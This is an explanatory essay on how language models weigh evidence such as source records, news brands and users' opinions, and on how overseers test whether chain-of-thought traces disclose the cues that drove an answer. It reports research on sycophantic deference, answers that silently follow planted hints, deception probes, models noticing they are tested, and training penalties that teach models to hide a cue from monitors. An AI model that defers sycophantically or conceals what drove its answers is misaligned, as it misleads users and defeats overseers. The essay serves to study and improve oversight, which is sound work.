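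A negative text-order effect means a model favours what it reads last. Qwen3.5-27B did this strongly, while InternVL3.5-14B favoured what it read first, with an effect of 39.4 points.

Zhang and colleagues also added a trusted record of where the binder was at 14:00, which gave the question a correct answer. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.4 and both Qwen models in the table then scored 100%. A developer who tested only questions like this one, with known answers, would see no difference between these models.

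### Judging a profile without an answer key

Without correct answers, a cue's large effect on a model's responses doesn't show that the model performs well. Judging these profiles as good or bad requires a criterion for which cues deserve weight.

If we take the records at face value, a report from the better source has a likelihood ratio of 7, and one from the other source has a ratio of 1. If the two places start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the better source's version a probability of 87.5%, so a model should always side with it, as GPT-6 Sol does. But a model that starts with odds above 7 to 1 for one place should choose that place whichever source has the better record. The records could therefore reasonably have no effect on a model's choices if it has strong prior beliefs about where things are.

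The same reasoning applies to independence. Two independent reports from good sources multiply the odds by 49, while two copies of one report multiply them by 7. Independence should change the choice only if the prior odds against the reports lie between 7 and 49 to 1. Independence had a tiny effect on GPT-6 Sol's choices, but this may mean only that one good report was enough. In another test, where two messengers passed on either one observation or two, independence changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points.

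GPT-5.4's large effect is harder to defend. The model responded to independence almost as strongly when the sources had been right only half the time, and Claude Opus 4.7's response was stronger in that case. Two independent reports from sources that do no better than chance are worth no more than one. Eight cases may be too few to prove a source worthless, but poor records should still have reduced the effect.

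The assessment changes under other criteria. On the measurement view, attending to independence is a strength. Someone who accepts Smith's normic standard might prefer to suspend judgment, but the test requires the model to choose. Qwen3.5-27B's reliance on text order counts against it on all these views, because the experimenters varied the order independently of the facts.

### Changing which cues a model uses

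Zhang and colleagues then tried to change how three Qwen models used the cues by adding text before the final question. None of the additions contained new evidence. The table shows the effect of swapping the sources' records, in percentage points, across all 500 scenarios.

| Text added | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of about the same length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
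| The relevant facts again, in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts, arranged as a ledger | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The ledger and a rule for weighing evidence | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The rule was to weigh each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when events happened, and not to let the order of the text decide the answer. For the two larger models, repeating the facts made the answers depend on the sources' records, and adding the rule made them depend on the records much more. Arranging the facts as a ledger had little effect. The smallest model's answers still did not depend on the records, but the rule raised its response to independent evidence from 36.2 to 58.2 points.

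The effect of text order fell from 41.8 to 1.7 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 26.7 to 1.4 in Qwen3.6-27B. Much of the drop was not due to the rule, since irrelevant text alone reduced the effect in Qwen3.5-27B to 16.0 points. The effect rose in the smallest model. All three models still correctly answered every question that had a verified answer.

A short instruction can change which cues some models follow without reducing their accuracy where accuracy can be measured. The experimenters chose in advance which criteria the instruction would use. Someone who held the moral view could write a different instruction, such as one that forbids using a source's social group, and would also have no answer key to show that it was right.

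### News brands and other signs of authority

The models in these tests read each source's record in the prompt, but a familiar name can have a similar effect without one. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) studied vision-language models, which read images as well as text. They made screenshots of six neutral news articles, varied the masthead among eight outlets, and asked the models whether each was "a credible, trustworthy news source". They measured the log-odds of "yes", the logarithm of the model's odds of answering "yes" rather than "no".

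For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the log-odds of "yes" ranged from 6.32 for *The New York Times* (about 556 to 1 in favour) to −4.59 for the *National Enquirer* (about 98 to 1 against). The ranking correlated at 0.88 with ratings of factual reporting from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, though with only eight outlets the true correlation could be far lower. The model overrated the *Daily Mail*, which the website rates low. Even when the logo had no readable name, the log-odds had a range of 7.08.

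Liao and Cao then wrote well-sourced and suspicious versions of the same facts. The brand affected the model's answer about 1.8 times as much as the content did, and the model still answered "yes" when a suspicious article carried a reputable brand. Across seven models, an outlet's name, logo or web domain could outweigh the content, while a named author, an appeal to authority in the text or the page layout could not.

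Liao and Cao regard this reliance on brands as mostly warranted, though mistaken about particular outlets. The question was about the source, not whether the article was true, so the comparison with content is less damaging than it may seem. A reader could reasonably still call a newspaper trustworthy after seeing one badly sourced article. Imitation is the greater danger, because anyone can put a respected logo on a false story.

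People and models can also disagree about who counts as an authority. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (November 2026) attributed the same empty, spiritual-sounding statements to either a scientist or a spiritual leader.

In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), people rated the scientist more credible than the spiritual leader, at 4.34 versus 3.69 on average, but models favored the spiritual leader in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt format. When the statements used the vocabulary of physics instead, the models gave the spiritual leader much lower ratings. They seem to have relied on whether the speaker suited the subject. That is a sensible cue to expertise, but these statements would be uninformative from any speaker.

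Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) found in *From Evidence to Belief* that evidence from reputable sources raised the stated confidence of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o but did not always improve their answers. Irrelevant evidence, which should leave confidence unchanged, lowered GPT-3.5's average confidence on science questions from 85% to 71%.

### When a user's opinion is evidence

The most disputed cue is the user's opinion. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with users more than the evidence warrants. But some agreement is warranted, because a user may know something the model does not.

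Suppose the two witnesses' records make it 69% likely that the bridge had already fallen, and the user says it was still standing. If the user has independent information and is right about such things 60% of the time, the odds that it had fallen drop from 9:4 to 3:2, or 60%. If the user has only read the same two accounts, the opinion adds little or nothing, and the model should stay near 69%. A drop to 40% would be too large in either case.

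*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes treating an opinion as evidence from flattering the user by asking a model for the same probability in three ways. The first prompt contains no opinion, the second says that a named third person believes the outcome will occur, and the third says "I believe" it will. The change from the first prompt to the second measures the effect of hearing an opinion at all. Any further change from the second to the third counts as sycophancy.

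They measured these changes in log-odds because evidence with a given likelihood ratio adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the model's starting probability. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses the same measure for how much weight models give to scientific findings. Attributing the opinion to the user rather than a third party raised the odds by about 7% or 8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, and more than tripled them for the smallest Llama model.

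This comparison assumes that the user knows no more than the third person. That is reasonable when a stranger guesses how a conversation will end, which is one of the tasks in the study, but not when a doctor describes a patient.

Atwell and colleagues also compare each answer with what Bayes' theorem implies from the model's own probability estimates. If a model assigns an outcome a 50% chance, and assigns some evidence a 60% chance of appearing if the outcome occurs and 30% if it does not, it should assign the outcome a 67% chance given the evidence. The comparison needs no answer key, so it works even for moral judgments. But the calculation leaves out the user's opinion, so it counts any change in response to that opinion as an error, even when the user is well informed.

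Even with no opinion in the prompt, the models' typical errors by this standard were between 20 and 45 percentage points. Adding the user's opinion changed the overall error by less than 6 points. It usually increased the error when a model had reacted too strongly to the evidence, and reduced it when the model had reacted too weakly. Flattery can therefore lower the error of a model that underreacts to evidence without improving its reasoning.

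Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, try to remove the evidence from the user's message altogether. They wrote prompts about 349 factual claims in which users sounded more or less convinced, and discarded prompts that offered new evidence or arguments. Other language models then estimated the probability that each prompt and reply expressed. The score is the slope b in:

log-odds in the reply = a + b × log-odds in the prompt

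multiplied by 100, with a separate a for each claim. Suppose a model with a score of 28 would express 50% to a neutral user. It would express about 40% to a user who sounded 20% sure and 60% to one who sounded 80% sure.

| Model | Score in conversation | Score when given a task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
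| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

All 18 models deferred more when the user assigned a task that assumed the claim was true, such as writing a sign about a health risk. The test used only tasks where an accurate answer mattered. Botas and colleagues warn that a model could also score low because it is too rigid to respond to good evidence.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models suggested answers to factual questions and attributed them either to the user or to a trustworthy source such as a textbook. Half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of the source's, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also distinguished less between an unsupported opinion and a credible source. Its adoption rates differed by 6 percentage points, compared with 20 for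 Sonnet 5.

Seeking the user's approval does not seem to explain much of this deference. In another test, the models followed a user's mistaken belief about as often when told only an independent grader would see the answer. They also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose.

The researchers then set to zero the 1,000 weights that contributed most to sycophancy in each of two small open models. The models deferred less to users but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophantic models rely too heavily on one kind of information within a generally useful process, and they leave open how much a user's claimed expertise should count. Their questions had known answers, so they could identify clear cases of excessive deference. In the bridge case, the right amount of deference depends on how the user came to believe what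 they said.

Deference can also mislead the user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that even a perfectly rational user becomes overconfident by treating a reply shaped by their own opinion as independent evidence.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* describes the update a user makes when a model echoes their view as circular. It is much like counting a copied report twice. Suppose a user is 60% sure that the bridge was standing, and the model agrees only because the user said so. If the user takes the model for an independent witness who is right 80% of the time, their confidence will rise to 86%, although they have learned nothing about the bridge.

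## How to judge a model's reasoning when it rests on a proxy

The user could avoid this mistake by knowing why the model agreed. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought or trace, before they answer. If the model wrote there that it was deferring to the user, the user would know its agreement added no evidence.

An overseer who reads a trace needs to know which cue moved the answer, whether the model disclosed it, and whether it was acceptable. To identify the cue, the overseer must change something in the prompt or inside the model and see whether the answer changes. The overseer can then check whether the trace discloses that cue. These steps don't show whether the cue was acceptable, which depends on how it relates to the bridge and on which of the six views one holds.

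A model can be candid about which proxy it used and still choose a poor one, or discuss a good proxy and not use it. It might say openly that it believed a witness for sounding confident, which is candid but perhaps mistaken. It might also write at length about the witnesses' records without using them, since models can recognize which witness has the better record and still ignore it.

### What an overseer can see

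Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four tiers of access:

1. the model's internal activity
2. the raw trace
3. a processed trace, such as a summary that the developer releases instead
4. the explanation that the user finally sees

Each step down the list can lose or distort information. For example, a summary might leave out the model's uncertainty about whether a townsperson copied a report, making the verdict look more certain than it was.

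A reasoning step is faithful if its content reflects the computation that produced the answer. A behaviour is monitorable if a particular monitor, human or machine, can detect it in new cases more accurately than a simple baseline. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor, unlike faithfulness. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability more broadly, as how well we can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

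Li and colleagues show that a monitor can fail for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. They had DeepSeek-14B, a small reasoning model, look for security flaws in computer code. A jury of three OpenAI models then saw the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer, and labelled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury matched the human label in 42% of cases, whereas labelling every analysis correct would have matched it in 53%. Across analyses by three models, the jury recognized only 4 of 34 incorrect ones. Two people who judged the same material agreed moderately well, so the jury's failure is better evidence about the jury than about the traces. Li and colleagues expect newer models to make better monitors, but even a perfect monitor might succeed when the trace is unfaithful.

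### Planting a hint

To test whether a model discloses what influenced its answer, researchers usually add a misleading hint to the question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint but never mentions the hint in its trace, they count the trace as unfaithful. Several teams have used this design, including Yanda Chen and colleagues in 2025.

Li and colleagues ran a test with 398 multiple-choice questions, each in four versions. The first had no hint, the second stated that an expert endorsed a certain wrong option, the third presented that option as the user's own belief, and the fourth moved a wrong option to the top of the list. The expert's endorsement had the largest effect. DeepSeek-14B chose the expert's wrong option on 112 questions, including 48 that it had answered correctly without a hint. On one of these, it first answered that a passage by Pope Urban II about Jerusalem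 concerned pilgrimage, then switched to trade routes when the prompt said a Stanford professor preferred that answer.

In a small set of cases chosen for closer study, 73% of the traces mentioned the expert. A mention shows that the model noticed the hint, but not how the hint affected the answer. A monitor based on GPT-5.4 correctly sorted 22 cases into changed and unchanged answers, but a rule based only on the final answer did too, because every changed answer was the hinted one and every unchanged answer was correct. That rule wouldn't work for the bridge, because a model that agrees with an expert may have good reasons of its own.

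Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, ran a larger test on 15 open-weight models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Their hints concerned the user's preferences. For example, a question about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees came with a hint that the user was liberal or conservative. The hints appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Some stated the preference outright, while others required the model to infer it from raw material such as emails or browsing history.

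They also set a stricter standard than a mention. The trace had to record a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. If F is the share of answers that follow the preference, and V is the share of those answers whose traces record the decision, then:

share of silent adoption = F × (1 − V)

If half of all answers follow the preference and 40% of those disclose it, 30% of all answers adopt it silently.

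All 15 models disclosed the decision more often when the hint was explicit, and more often when it came from the user than from a tool. The gap between user and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the user-tool gap in silent adoption by at most 7 points. The gap matters for questions like the one about the flood, because a model that searches an archive receives the accounts through a tool.

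Some of the silent adoption may be coincidence. Every scenario appeared with hints for both sides, so a model that picked a side while ignoring the hint would still match it half the time. The models' answers matched the hint in 43% to 58% of cases, depending on the condition. Gema and colleagues kept only cases in which the model had taken no firm position without a hint, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

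### Finding the cue

Changing one cue in the prompt at a time is the most direct way to find out which cues affected an answer, but it can miss a cue when another supports the same answer. Suppose a model rates a witness as credible if the witness has either a good record or a confident tone. If a witness has both, removing only one doesn't change the rating, so an overseer would have to remove both to discover that they matter.

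Overseers with access to the model's internal activity can also use probes, the simple classifiers used earlier to look for truth. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score by cheating, and Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies it and probes that detect that signal. But a probe may detect something that merely accompanies the behaviour. Li and colleagues' probes could tell from the model's activity whether a trace contained certain steps of security reasoning, but a classifier given only the text did about as well.

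Deception probes have a similar weakness. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two existing probes on statements made without intent to deceive. In some, the model was openly sarcastic or played a medieval peasant with false beliefs. In others, it recited or translated a deceptive line it had been given. The probes often flagged these statements as deception. Their developers had already acknowledged that the probes might detect deception as a topic. In the flood case, a probe meant to show that a model used a witness's social group could likewise react whenever the accounts discuss that group.

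Removing a feature from the model's internal activity gives stronger evidence that the model used it. Li and colleagues took the part of the activity that their probe read and replaced it with its average value. This changed the model's verdict on 15 of 59 pieces of code. Doing the same to random parts changed between 5 and 11 verdicts, so only the excess is evidence that the model used the probe's feature.

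This method helps distinguish models that behave alike. If every nurse in the training data is a woman and every professor is a man, a classifier that relies on gender gives the same answers there as one that relies on profession. As an example of evidence about causes, Gupta and colleagues cite Marks and colleagues (2025), who intervened on the internal features behind a classifier's behaviour.

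Researchers can also copy activity from one run of a model into another. Let m be the model's preference for the correct answer over the hinted one. The share of the preference that the copied activity restores is:

R = (m with copied activity − m with hint) / (m without hint − m with hint)

If m is 4 without the hint and −2 with it, and copying raises it to 1, then R is 3/6, or one half. Li and colleagues tried seven tests of this kind on the expert hints. None established that copying restored more in cases where the hint had changed the answer than in comparison cases. The hint plainly affected the model, but they could not trace the effect to a compact part of it.

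Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes 129 two-option questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered perfectly. Adding a statement that the user intended harm cut its accuracy to 48.1%, and suppressing a single internal feature related to refusal raised it back to 93%. Changing the prompt showed that the stated intent affected the model's answers, and suppressing the feature showed that much of this effect depended on that feature.

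A cue may still influence a model after the usual tests stop showing that influence. Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a similar problem in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They studied methods meant to make models forget hazardous knowledge and found that most appeared to hide it instead. Gupta and colleagues add that the internal direction that best predicts a behaviour often differs from the one that best controls it.

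### Translating internal activity into text

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer tool that produces readable descriptions of a model's internal activity. One copy of the model turns a piece of that activity into a short text, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. On 26% of the problems in a popular coding set, the texts indicated that Claude was aware of being tested. The figure was below 1% for real conversations that users had agreed to share.

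Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the autoencoders' training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations. The explanations sometimes contain invented details. An overseer can catch those about the prompt by rereading it, but cannot check claims about the model's reasons this way. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. The explanations can also reveal traits that a model has inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation. This shows that the model represents the trait, but does not establish that the trait affected an answer.

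These tools matter more as written reasoning becomes less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to understand neural networks fully and towards safety work that could help within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from the UK government's tests that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

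Nobody observes a model's real reasons directly, so a probe's output or a translated text is a proxy for them. Suppose 2% of a model's answers depend on a witness's social group, and a detector flags 90% of those answers and 10% of the others. Correct flags make up 1.8% of all answers and false alarms 9.8%, so a flagged answer has only a 16% chance of being a real case. Unlike a historian studying a flood, an overseer with access to the model can run it again with a different prompt.

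### Two traces with the same verdict

Suppose a miller wrote that the bridge had already fallen when the water came, and a ferryman wrote that the water brought it down. The miller has been right about other matters 90% of the time and the ferryman 80%. A schoolteacher repeats the ferryman's version. The miller writes firmly and the ferryman hesitantly. In what we can call the source trace, a model reasons:

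> The miller has the better record. The schoolteacher agrees with the ferryman but seems to have copied his account, so the schoolteacher's report adds nothing. The bridge had probably already fallen (69%).

In the audience trace, a model reasons:

> The miller is sure of the facts and the ferryman is not. A historian would find the miller more convincing and would expect me to agree. There is a 69% probability that the bridge had already fallen.

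The verdicts are identical, so the overseer first needs to check whether each trace describes what influenced the answer. The table shows what should happen to the 69% if the trace does.

| Change to the prompt | If the source trace is accurate | If the audience trace is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the miller's and ferryman's records | Falls to 31% | No change |
| Add that the schoolteacher saw the bridge independently and is right 80% of the time | Falls to 36% | No change |
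| Make the miller hesitant and the ferryman firm | No change | Falls |
| Add that the historian trusts the ferryman | No change | Falls |

If a model wrote the source trace but its answer changed only with the wording, its stated reasons were not its real ones. If both traces pass, the overseer can then ask whether the cues were acceptable, and the six views differ on this.

| View | Records and independence | Tone and the historian's expected opinion |
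|---|---|---|
| Any predictive cue | Allowed | Allowed if they help to predict what happened, and not only what historians decide |
| Stability | Allowed if good records indicate true reports elsewhere too | Allowed only if they indicate the truth equally well elsewhere |
| Causal route | Allowed by the looser rule | Tone allowed only if something like a clear view made the miller confident; the opinion excluded |
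| Measurement | Allowed if the records cover similar matters | Not allowed until someone shows that they measure accuracy and not persuasiveness |
| The particular case | The record would be the same whatever happened to the bridge | Tone might depend on what the miller saw |
| Fairness | Allowed unless prejudice shaped the records | Doubtful if a firm tone mainly reveals social class |

The historian's expected opinion is the easiest proxy to reject. The historian has only the same accounts as the model and finds the miller convincing because of the tone, so a model that counts both the tone and the opinion counts the tone twice. It is also not honest for a model to answer with what its reader will believe instead of its own best guess.

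Tone is harder to judge. Suppose excavations have settled many old disputes, and the more confident witness was right in 60% of them. The likelihood ratio for tone is then 1.5. If tone and past record are independent sources of evidence, the odds that the bridge had fallen rise from 9:4 to 27:8, a probability of 77%. On the permissive view, the source trace is now the flawed one, because it leaves out useful evidence. Someone who holds the stability view would want to see the same 60% in different regions and periods. On the causal view, the overseer should also find out why confident witnesses were right more often, for instance by checking whether this still holds when the witnesses were equally close to the events.

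If we require evidence about the particular case, we may even have reason to prefer a report's tone to its writer's past record. If the miller wrote firmly about the bridge but hesitantly about events further off, the firmness is evidence about this report that a general record can't provide. But if the miller wrote firmly about everything, the firmness only reflects the miller's style.

Checking whether a proxy is fair requires another test. If wealthy families taught their children to write firmly, the overseer could check whether tone still predicts accuracy among witnesses of the same class. If it does not, tone is useful only because it reveals class, and someone who holds the moral view may reject it even though it predicts accuracy overall. The records need a similar check, because officials may have recorded poor witnesses' mistakes more often than wealthy witnesses' mistakes.

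The source trace also relies on the claim that the schoolteacher copied, a weakness that no general criterion exposes. Its verdict holds only if the probability of copying is above about 22%. Below that, the schoolteacher's agreement outweighs the miller's better record. To check for copying, a careful overseer would look for mistakes or unusual phrases that the ferryman and the schoolteacher share.

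### Penalizing a cue that the model mentions

An overseer who decides that confident wording is a bad cue might naturally penalize traces that mention it. Suppose the people who score the answers tend to trust confident witnesses, so relying on the wording raises a model's average reward by 0.2. The table compares two penalties of 0.5 each.

| What the model does | No penalty | Penalty for mentioning the wording | Penalty if rewording changes the answer |
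|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the wording and mentions it | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Uses the wording silently | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Does not use the wording | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If training penalizes a model for mentioning a cue, the model earns the most reward by using the cue without mentioning it. The overseer would see the mentions disappear and might think the model had stopped using the cue. Bowen Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that pressure on a model's reasoning could encourage this kind of concealment. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) says the ability to monitor written reasoning may be fragile and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

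There is still a case for such penalties, because doing nothing leaves the 0.2 reward in place and training continues to teach the bad cue. A penalty can also work when a model has to write a thought down to use it, as in a long calculation. But favouring the more confident of two witnesses takes hardly any reasoning, and Lindsey's remarks about Mythos 5.2 suggest that models need to write down less than they used to. If developers worry that users will read something demeaning about a witness's social group, they can keep it out of the final answer and leave the raw trace alone for overseers.

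Penalizing the effect of the cue avoids the incentive to hide it, as the last column shows. Developers can do this without knowing what happened to the bridge, but they must know in advance which cue to test. A model could also learn to use a related feature that the rewording doesn't change, or to recognize the tests. And if confident wording helps predict the truth, the penalty will make the answers less accurate.

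Another possibility is to reward accurate disclosure separately. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B, in which the model answers questions about what it does in its usual role as an assistant. In part of the training, the observer predicts how an edit to the prompt would change the assistant's behaviour, and the prediction is checked by running the assistant on the edited prompt. The observer's reward depends only on accuracy, so making the assistant look good doesn't increase it.

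On tests that included sycophancy and cheating, the observer scored a random case of bad behaviour higher than a random innocent case 91% of the time on average. The figure was 83% for a separate model that read the transcripts and 78% for asking the assistant directly. Two larger models trained on the same data did worse, at 68% and 65%, which suggests that sharing the assistant's internal activity helps. The training also made the assistant easier for other methods to monitor. But if developers penalized the assistant for what the observer reported, they might bring back the incentive to hide the cue, because the two roles share the same weights.
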